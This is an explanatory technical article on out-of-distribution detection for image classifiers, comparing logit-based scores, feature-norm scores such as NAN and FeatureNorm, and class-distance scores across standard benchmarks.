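# Feature norms and class distances in out-of-distribution detection, for two-class and many-class tasks

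## How a trained classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. These inputs usually come from classes absent from training, while inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every image to one of those ten classes, even if the image is an X-ray or a page of handwriting. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that belong to none of the ten classes. The surrounding system can then pass a flagged input to a person, switch to a safe mode or withhold an answer.

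Most detectors use numbers the classifier already computes, without changing the classifier. One example is the feature vector, the classifier's internal summary of an input. Its length (its norm) and its distance from the feature vectors of the known classes can each help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but how the two interact is much less settled.

### From image to prediction

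Take a photograph $x$ and a classifier with $K$ classes. All layers but the last act as an encoder: they turn the pixels into a feature vector $z$, often around a thousand numbers long. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ per class, and computes a raw output, or logit, for each class:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad \text{or for all classes at once} \qquad f(x) = Wz + b.$$

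The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". It also depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (9, 5, 4) both give the first class 97.6%, because adding 4 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Because the exponential grows fast, even a modest lead of 4 makes one class about 55 times as probable as its rival. An unfamiliar image therefore gets a confident label whenever its features favour one class somewhat over the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*,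 fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and measured a mean confidence of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem that explains this for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with $\alpha$, and the confidence in the leading class tends to 100%. The result holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

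Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a milder form of the effect occurs in practice. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. They also proved that if a network's logits shrink toward zero with distance from the training points, its confidence far from all of those points is close to $1/K$, an even split among the $K$ classes.

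### Scores and how to grade them

A classifier's confidence can be too high on OOD inputs and still help detect them, as long as it is usually higher on ID inputs. In the digits experiment, a random digit image got higher confidence than a random noise image in about 90% of pairs, even though confidence on the noise images averaged 91%.

A post-hoc score is a number $S(x)$ computed from a trained model without retraining it. The detector accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Developers usually set $\tau$ on ID data alone, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs, because they can't know what the OOD inputs will look like.

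In every formula below, a higher score means more ID-like. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) flips the sign of its score to fit this convention, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) use higher scores to mean more OOD-like.

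Suppose five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD images score 7.5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so we can compute it by counting the pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The ID images at 9 and 8 score higher than all five OOD images, those at 7 and 6 score higher than four each, and the one at 3 scores higher than two. That is 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

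FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 3. Three of the five OOD images are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 60%. If the lowest-scoring ID image scored 5.5 instead of 3, the AUROC would rise to 22/25, or 0.88, and FPR95 would fall to 20%. A single low-scoring ID image can therefore largely determine FPR95 while having little effect on the AUROC.

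The "positives" in this definition are ID inputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Swapping which class is positive and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95, so FPR95 figures from papers that use different conventions may not be comparable.

### Three scores from the logits

Three simple scores serve as baselines in most comparisons, and all of them need only the logits:

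$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x), \qquad S_{\text{E}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the confidence itself. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) introduced the maximum logit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score. The energy itself is $-S_{\text{E}}$, and their general formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.

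Taking the logarithm of the first score ties the three together:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{ML}}(x) - S_{\text{E}}(x).$$

Liu and colleagues base their case for energy on this identity. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards much of what separates ID from OOD. In the earlier example, logits of (5, 1, 0) and (9, 5, 4) gave the same confidence, but their energy scores are 5.02 and 9.02. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant disease images, also prefers energy on the grounds that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits. Liu and colleagues illustrate the point with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house-number photograph, which had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network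 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC changed far less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues worried instead about the number of classes. When a classifier has many classes, some look alike, and it may split the probability for an ordinary photograph of a bird among several similar species. MSP then drops even though the photograph is familiar. This splitting doesn't affect the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 0.901 for MSP and 0.902 for the maximum logit. Using the maximum logit raised the average from 0.852 to 0.872 on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, and from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene.

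Energy and maximum logit usually behave similarly. $S_{\text{E}}$ exceeds $S_{\text{ML}}$ by at most $\log K$, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes, and the difference is close to zero when one logit is much larger than the rest.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs. But adding the same amount to every logit of an input leaves the standard training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the overall level that energy measures. Later results are consistent with this doubt. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets and found an average FPR95 of 52.7% for MSP, 49.0% for the maximum logit and 53.0% for energy. The absolute size of the logits can be informative in one network and badly misleading in another. Energy cut FPR95 from 36.5% to 27.2% for one ConvNeXtV2 model but raised it from 72.0%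 to 95.9% for a ResNet50.

### The usual test beds

A benchmark pairs one ID dataset with several OOD datasets that, at least on paper, share no classes with it. The pairings that Zhang and colleagues fixed in OpenOOD v1.5 are the common reference:

| ID dataset | Classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
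| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN house numbers. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs are obviously different. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), classed images as near-OOD if they differed from the training data only in what they depict, and as far-OOD if they also differed in visual domain. That works for CIFAR-10, where bottles and apples are near and digits are far. The distinction becomes ambiguous with a thousand ID classes, so for ImageNet-1K Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined. Other measures group the datasets differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under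 Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) measured distances between datasets with a separate image-and-text model and put SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR-10.

On these test beds, the three baselines' AUROCs for CIFAR-10 are within about 0.005 of each other on both near-OOD and far-OOD. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, all three score around 0.76 on near-OOD. Keeping the size of the logits helps only on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, where the AUROC is 0.852 for MSP, 0.896 for the maximum logit and 0.895 for energy.

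Some OOD datasets contain many images of objects from the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. They found objects from its thousand classes in 59.5% of the clear cases in Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. If a detector correctly recognises such an object and accepts the image, this counts as a false positive, so contamination penalises good detectors most. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, removing the contaminated images lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the known classes.

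Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a remedy, with 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set for ImageNet, is heavily contaminated, so results on NINCO alone deserve more weight than the near-OOD average.

Even NINCO is fairly easy for the best current models. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that, on careful re-examination, showed none of the thousand classes. Among the 21 post-hoc scores they tried on one strong model, EVA02-L, the best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. Human labellers had once mistaken every one of these images for a known class, so the set is hard by selection and gives little evidence of how often such images turn up in use. AUROC and FPR95 also rank the new set's difficulty differently. Compared with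 the hardest older dataset, it has a slightly better top AUROC (0.842 against 0.833) but a much worse top FPR95 (65.0% against 48.2%).

### Two meanings of "binary"

Every detector makes a binary decision, to accept or reject an input, regardless of how many classes the task has. Yahiaoui and colleagues, for example, describe OOD detection as binary classification even though the underlying network separates $K$ classes. A two-class (binary) task has $K = 2$, such as telling positive from negative film reviews, and a many-class (multiclass) task has $K > 2$, such as classifying ImageNet images into a thousand classes.

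The value of $K$ changes what the scores can register. With two classes, MSP depends on a single number, the gap between the two logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|}}.$$

With two classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't fall below 0.5, whereas with a thousand classes it can fall to 0.001. MSP can still work with two classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small two-class classifier on film reviews and reached an AUROC of 0.95 with MSP when the OOD inputs were reviews of other products. But that is one simple text model, and nearly all the standard test beds have ten classes or more. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that benchmark studies have mostly overlooked the effect of the number of training classes.

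### Where the norm comes in

The baselines above all pass the feature vector $z$ through the output layer, which combines its length and direction. Each logit is $\|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $z$ and the weight vector $w_k$ of class $k$. Doubling the length of $z$ doubles everything in the logit except the offset $b_k$, so the maximum logit and the energy already depend on the norm of $z$.

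Distance scores compare $z$ directly with the training features, without using the output layer. The length of $z$ affects these scores too, sometimes for the worse. In one of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, OOD images with short feature vectors were close to the known classes and were mistaken for ID. Dividing every vector by its length made many of these images detectable. Yet if OOD inputs tend to have short feature vectors, a short vector is evidence that an input is OOD, and dividing by length discards that evidence. This leaves open whether a norm term adds information to a distance or hides it, and whether the answer is the same for two classes as for a thousand.

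## The feature norm as a score

A detector can use the length of the feature vector on its own, which is the most direct way to find out whether length carries any information. The usual choices are the L1 norm and the L2 norm:

$$S_{L1}(x) = \|z\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |z_i|, \qquad S_{L2}(x) = \|z\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}.$$

Neither score needs an output layer, class labels or stored training features.

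The L1 and L2 norms can rank two feature vectors differently. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5, because for a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when activity is spread over more neurons. The L1 norm lies between the L2 norm and $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm, where $d$ is the number of features. With 2,048 features, the L1 norm can be up to about 45 times the L2 norm.

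Earlier layers have norms too. In a convolutional network, each of these layers outputs a feature map: a stack of $M$ grids, called channels, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the negative values in each channel $A_c$ by zero, take the channel's L2 norm and average over channels. They call the result FeatureNorm:

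$$S_{\text{FN}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_c(i,j),\,0)^2}.$$

All these scores assume that unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) made an early observation of this kind in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, using two-dimensional feature vectors so that they could plot them, and then fed it Devanagari characters. The characters often had shorter vectors than the digits, though the two groups overlapped a good deal.

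### Why training might lengthen familiar features

Each logit is $\|w_k\|_2\,\|z\|_2\cos\theta_k$ plus an offset. The feature norm $\|z\|_2$ is the same in all $K$ logits, so without offsets it can't change which class has the largest logit. A larger norm does widen the gaps between the logits in that case, which raises the confidence.

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. To see how it depends on length, write $z = r u$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ a direction of length 1, and let $g_k = w_k \cdot u$. The loss and its slope in $r$ are then

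$$L(r) = -r g_y + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r g_k}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dr} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k g_k - g_y.$$

The sum in the slope is the average of the $g_k$, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the correct class has the largest $g_k$, this average is below $g_y$, so the slope is negative and a longer vector lowers the loss. If a wrong class has the largest $g_k$ by a clear margin, the slope is positive and a shorter vector lowers the loss.

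With two classes and $g = (1, 0)$, the loss falls from 0.31 at $r = 1$ to 0.02 at $r = 4$ when the first class is correct. When the second class is correct, the loss rises from 1.31 to 4.02 over the same range, and a vector of length zero would give a lower loss of 0.69.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network without offsets on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature norm of test images from known and unknown classes. The norms started out similar, but those of the known classes grew much more during training, and the norm alone became a good score. In their explanation, training keeps the feature vectors of hard or uncertain examples short, and the network treats an image from a new class as another uncertain example.

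The second half of that explanation doesn't follow from the loss, which contains no OOD inputs. Dhamija and colleagues proved that, in a network without offsets, a zero feature vector gives every class the same probability, so a short vector is one way for a network to give uncertain predictions. They also point out that some directions may be at right angles to every $w_k$. A vector along such a direction gives every class the same probability whatever its length, so the classifier can be completely undecided about an input with a long feature vector.

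Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, instead argue that a ReLU neuron activates when it detects a feature of the training classes. OOD images contain fewer such features, so fewer neurons activate and the norm is smaller. If so, the norm should be small only for images that lack those features. A photograph of an unknown animal may contain many of them, such as fur, eyes and legs, so its norm may not be small.

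Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to the cross-entropy account on other grounds. They trained a network with weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights toward zero. Feature norms shrank overall during training, but the gap between ID and OOD inputs remained obvious, so growth in the norm can't be what creates it.

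This objection refutes the claim that training keeps making ID features longer. It is weaker against the relative claim that weight decay shrinks all features while the loss still favours longer vectors for easy inputs than for hard ones. Vaze and colleagues also used weight decay, yet the known classes' feature norms grew in their network.

Networks trained with cosine similarity are harder to explain with the cross-entropy account. In several of their experiments, Park and colleagues divided the network's final output vector by its length before computing the logits. If we ignore offsets, doubling the features of the last hidden layer then does not change the loss, so minimizing the loss does not directly favor longer features.

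*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (Shalev, Adi and Keshet, 2018) used a similar set-up, training networks to predict word vectors for the class names with a loss that depends only on the angle between the predicted and correct vectors. The length of the predicted vectors still separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.972 for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. Since the loss does not directly reward length, something else must produce the gap in such networks.

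### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues' own explanation is that the L1 norm of a layer is approximately the maximum logit of a second, cruder classifier hidden in the network. They construct this classifier in three steps.

First, they write the logits as a linear function of the layer's features, $f_k(x) = c_k \cdot z$. For the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, $c_k$ is the weight vector $w_k$. For an earlier layer, $c_k$ also depends on the input, because the input determines which of the later ReLU neurons are on.

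Next, they keep only the signs of these weights. Let $b_k = \operatorname{sign}(c_k)$, with $+1$ for positive entries and $-1$ for all others. Each neuron now counts either for class $k$ or against it.

Finally, they define the hidden classifier's logits as

$$h_k(x) = b_k \cdot z = \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_{ki}\, z_i.$$

No choice of signs can make this sum larger than $\sum_i |z_i|$, so $h_k(x) \leq \|z\|_1$ for every class. The two are equal if every active neuron counts in favour of class $k$. The theorem uses a slightly stricter condition, $\operatorname{sign}(z) = b_y$, which means that the active neurons are exactly those that count in favour of the correct class $y$. Park and colleagues argue that training moves features toward this alignment, so that the L1 norm converges to $h_y(x)$. If the vectors $b_k$ of all other classes also make an angle of more than 90° with $z$, their hidden logits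 are negative, and $h_y(x)$ is the largest.

For inputs without perfect alignment, the theorem gives an error bound:

$$0 \;\leq\; \|z\|_1 - h_k(x) \;\leq\; \|z\|_\infty \,\|\operatorname{sign}(z) - b_k\|_1,$$

where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest activation. The second factor is twice the number of neurons whose on-off state disagrees with class $k$. The proof takes one line: since $|z_i| = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,z_i$, the difference is $\sum_i (\operatorname{sign}(z_i) - b_{ki})\,z_i$, and replacing every activation by the largest one can only increase the total. With ReLU features the difference has an exact value too, namely twice the total activation of the neurons that count against class $k$.

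For example, suppose a layer with four neurons and two classes has weights $c_1 = (0.8, 0.5, -0.4, -0.6)$ and $c_2 = (-0.5, -0.3, 0.7, 0.2)$. Their signs are $b_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $b_2 = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$.

| Input | Features $z$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | L1 norm | Norm minus $h_1$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, class 1 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, weak response | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
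| Unfamiliar, strong response | (3, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The familiar input switches on exactly the neurons that count for class 1, so its norm equals its hidden confidence. Both unfamiliar inputs switch on one neuron from each side, so the hidden classifier favors neither class. The norm detects the weak unfamiliar input but ranks the strong one above the familiar input.

So a low norm guarantees low hidden confidence, but the converse doesn't hold. Park and colleagues' corollary about OOD inputs handles this by assuming that an OOD input's hidden confidence is low enough to stay below that of every ID input, even after adding the error bound. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that OOD inputs have lower confidence under certain regularity conditions, but whether a given network meets the full assumption has to be tested empirically.

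The predicted alignment occurs on ID data. Park and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked the hidden classifier in each layer. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate, and both the sign disagreement and the difference between the norm and the largest hidden logit fell.

The hidden classifier's maximum logit and the feature's L1 norm perform differently on OOD data, which suggests that they are not equal for every input. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR95 of 36.9%, against 0.924 and 43.0% for the L1 norm in the same kind of network.

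The theorem also holds only for the L1 norm. Park and colleagues extend the idea to other norms with inequalities like the $\sqrt{d}$ bound above, which are loose in high dimensions.

### What the labels have to do with it

The construction doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so Park and colleagues predicted that learning to distinguish any set of classes would produce a norm gap. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images under five labelling schemes. For each scheme, they measured how well the L1 norm separated six OOD datasets from the training images and from unseen test images.

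| Labels | Number of classes | Separates OOD from training images? | Does this carry over to test images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image | One per image | Yes | No |
| The same, with randomly altered copies of each image | One per image | Yes | Yes |
| Random binary labels | 2 | Yes | No |
| One label for all images | 1 | No | No separation to carry over |

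Training with a single label, which gives the network nothing to tell apart, didn't improve detection. Every labelling scheme with at least two classes made the norm separate OOD inputs from training images, even when the labels were random. The separation carried over to test images only when the members of each class had something in common, as when images are labelled by object or when each class consists of altered copies of one image. Park and colleagues link telling classes apart to memorisation, and learning what the members of a class share to generalisation.

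They also used entropy to measure how much each neuron's on-off state varied across images. Entropy is highest when a neuron is on for half the images and zero when it is always on or always off. Training with several classes raised this entropy, and in those networks higher entropy was associated with better detection. Training with one label made the on-off patterns nearly identical across images.

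The random-label network is a two-class classifier, so this experiment shows that a norm gap can occur without many classes. The theorem doesn't require many classes either, since with $K = 2$ some neurons can count for one class and the rest for the other, as in the four-neuron example.

But random labels make an unusual two-class task, because the network can fit them only by memorising each image's label, which requires it to distinguish images that look almost alike. A network that separates cats from dogs can succeed with far fewer distinctions, and may ignore most of the features that would distinguish a picture of a ship from its training images. Park and colleagues didn't train on two meaningful classes, so their experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be in an ordinary binary classifier, where the geometry of two classes also matters.

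For binary tasks, evaluating the feature norm as a detector requires ID images that were not used in training. The random-label network would look like a good detector if OOD inputs were compared only with its training images. Comparison with fresh ID images shows that its norm distinguishes the particular images it was trained on, rather than ID images in general.

### Counting the silent neurons

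The hidden classifier's logit for the correct class is the total activation of the neurons that count for the class, minus the total activation of those that count against it. Training raises the first total and lowers the second. Because a ReLU neuron can't go below zero, the opposing neurons add nothing to the L1 norm once they are off, so the norm no longer reflects how many of them there are.

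Park and colleagues' remedy is the negative-aware norm (NAN), which divides the L1 norm by the number of active neurons, written $\|z\|_0$:

$$S_{\text{NAN}}(x) = \frac{\|z\|_1}{\|z\|_0}.$$

For ReLU features, NAN is the average activation of the neurons that are on. The vectors (3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 5, but their NAN scores are 2.5 and 1.25. NAN doesn't help with the strong unfamiliar response in the example above, (3, 0, 3, 0), which scores 3, still higher than the familiar input.

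How much NAN improves on the plain norm depends on which layer the features come from. Some training methods add a small network, called a projection head, on top of the encoder. Park and colleagues usually took features from the projection head's hidden layer, and they compared these with features from the encoder's last layer, which averages each channel over the image. The figures below are averages over their OOD datasets.

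| ID dataset | Network and layer | L1 norm: AUROC, FPR95 | NAN: AUROC, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, averaged channels | 0.933, 40.4% | 0.936, 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, projection head | 0.924, 43.0% | 0.949, 30.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, averaged channels | 0.871, 44.7% | 0.863, 46.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50, projection head | 0.580, 95.2% | 0.923, 31.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16, added projection head | 0.638, 79.5% | 0.856, 60.2% |

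NAN performs about the same as the plain L1 norm on averaged channels, but much better in the projection heads of the ImageNet networks, where the L1 norm is close to useless. Park and colleagues suggest that averaging makes the neurons dependent on one another, so the network can't easily switch more of them off for ID images.

The norm itself contributes little to the ResNet-50 result. On the same four OOD datasets, the reciprocal of the number of active neurons alone averages an AUROC of 0.915 and an FPR95 of 33.1%. Multiplying it by the L1 norm improves these only slightly, to 0.923 and 31.6%. Doubling every feature value doesn't change the number of active neurons, so the combined score works here mainly because it measures sparsity. On CIFAR-10, where the L1 norm is a good score by itself, the two factors contribute more evenly.

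With the projection head, NAN compares well with the logit scores. Energy on the same ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.904 and an FPR95 of 39.6%. NAN was weaker on texture images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.970 for the best distance score. Park and colleagues attribute this to classifiers' overconfidence on far-OOD inputs.

The encoder of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ends in layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector and can erase the information in its length. Park and colleagues therefore trained a new projection head on top of the frozen encoder, so NAN isn't a purely post-hoc score for such models.

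Because NAN needs no class labels, Park and colleagues could also apply it when there was only one meaningful class. They trained a network on the images of one CIFAR-10 class, giving each image its own label, and treated the other nine classes as OOD. NAN's average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.921 for a nearest-neighbour distance. The number of meaningful classes seems to matter less than how finely the network learns to distinguish between images.

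### Choosing a better layer

Yu and colleagues started from a case where the feature norm worked poorly as a score. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last block of layers responded strongly to both OOD and ID images, and the norms of the two groups were hard to separate. The norms from the previous block separated them much more clearly.

To find the best block without any OOD data, they make substitute OOD images from the training set. They cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the pieces like a jigsaw puzzle, which preserves local texture but destroys the object. For each block they compute the NormRatio, the average over training images $x_i$ and their shuffled versions $\hat{x}_i$ of

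$$\frac{S_{\text{FN}}(x_i)}{S_{\text{FN}}(\hat{x}_i)},$$

and they choose the block with the largest value. A ratio below 1 means that shuffled images tend to have the larger norms. In the supplement to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, the ratios for the eight blocks of the ResNet-18 start at 0.83, reach 1.11 in the seventh block and drop to 0.97 in the last.

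Yu and colleagues then tested the selected blocks on six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K:

| ID dataset | Network | Selected block | Energy: AUROC, FPR95 | FeatureNorm: AUROC, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Second to last | 0.941, 29.7% | 0.944, 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | Second to last | 0.920, 28.7% | 0.973, 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | Third to last | 0.917, 46.5% | 0.912, 39.3% |
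| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | Second to last | 0.862, 58.4% | 0.916, 35.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | VGG16 | Last | 0.881, 53.5% | 0.941, 27.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | MobileNetV3 | Last | 0.875, 61.6% | 0.903, 35.6% |

The results behind these averages differ widely between OOD datasets. With the ResNet-18, FeatureNorm had an FPR95 of 7.1% on house numbers, compared with 30.5% for energy, but 62.5% on Places365 scenes, compared with 43.7% for energy. FeatureNorm also had a higher FPR95 than energy on Places365 with the other two CIFAR-10 networks.

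Yu and colleagues explain this by image complexity. Simple images such as house numbers activate few filters in any block except the last. Busy images activate the early blocks, which respond to edges, and their norms fall only in deeper blocks that respond to whole objects. Places365 images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs and differ mainly in what they depict. FeatureNorm therefore partly measures how much visual detail an image contains. That helps on the far-OOD sets that make up most of this benchmark, but it should help much less on near-OOD images, which Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests largely leave out.

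On ImageNet-1K, FeatureNorm was weakest with the ResNet-50, where a rival method that clips unusually large activations before computing energy reached an FPR95 of 31.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute this weakness to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages from the training data. In a standard ResNet block, batch normalisation comes after the convolution, and they argue that it can inflate the activations of OOD images. Moving it before the convolution in a ResNet-18 lowered average FPR95 from 25.7% to 21.0%.

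The block that NormRatio selects also depends on the substitute images. In the WideResNet-28, it selected the second-to-last block with either shuffled or upside-down images. With blurred images, it selected the fourth of the twelve blocks, because blurring removes the edges that early blocks respond to. NormRatio therefore finds the best block for the kind of OOD input that the substitutes imitate.

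The best type of norm also varies by network. The L2 norm did best in the WideResNet-28, with an FPR95 of 13.5% against 20.9% for the L1 norm. In the ResNet-18, the largest activation in each channel did best. The L1 norm came last in both networks, even though Park and colleagues' theorem singles it out.

### When unfamiliar images have longer vectors

All of these methods assume that OOD inputs have smaller norms than in-distribution inputs, at least in a well-chosen layer. Müller and Hein tested this on a range of ImageNet models, some of them pretrained on a larger dataset. Images from NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set, often had larger norms than ImageNet images, while artificial noise images tended to have smaller ones. They conclude that the basic assumption behind NAN fails for such models, and that norm-based scores may need special training schemes.

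This is stronger evidence against the norm than a poor average would be, because a score that ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs does worse than chance, rather than just separating them weakly. NINCO also lacks the contamination found in other ImageNet test sets, so hidden ID objects can't explain the long vectors. However, the result describes whole distributions, and individual NINCO images can still have short vectors, like the ones the distance score mistook for ID.

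Müller and Hein attribute the earlier pattern to "strong over-training and simple networks". Some details of the older experiments fit this. Park and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 networks for 800 passes through the data, and the L1 norm of the averaged channels in their ResNet-18 was a good score. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes and found little separation in its last block. Over-training is therefore a plausible explanation, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways, and none of the three groups isolated the effect of training length.

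Network size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the L1 feature norm of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K had an AUROC of 0.871 in Park and colleagues' tests, well above chance. Their OOD images were plants, scenes and textures, which are mostly easier to tell from ImageNet than NINCO images are. Architecture may also contribute. Many recent models end in layer normalisation, and Park and colleagues had to retrain part of their transformer because of it. After layer normalisation, the feature norm may not reflect how strongly the network responded to the image.

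Later work still relies on the older pattern. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations are higher for ID than for OOD inputs in most feature dimensions, and builds a detector on these statistics. *BootOOD* (2025) creates the pattern during training instead of assuming it. An additional output head learns to place blended images, which stand in for OOD inputs, at a smaller radius than real images.

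For an off-the-shelf model, a detector that rejects short feature vectors will catch noise but accept the NINCO images with long ones, and a detector that rejects long vectors will do the opposite. A better threshold can't fix this. Rejecting both extremes would help only with images whose norms fall outside the normal ID range, and Müller and Hein found that the norms of ID images already vary widely, both within and between classes.

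## Distance to the known classes as a score

A feature vector of ordinary length can still lie far from every known class. A distance score detects such a vector by measuring how far it is from the training features. Each score below negates the distance, so a higher score still means a more ID-like input.

### Distance and angle to the nearest class mean

The simplest summary of class $k$ is its class mean $\mu_k$, the average of its $N_k$ training feature vectors. Two scores need nothing else:

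$$S_{\text{Euc}}(x) = -\min_k \|z - \mu_k\|_2, \qquad S_{\cos}(x) = \max_k \frac{\mu_k \cdot z}{\|\mu_k\|_2\,\|z\|_2}.$$

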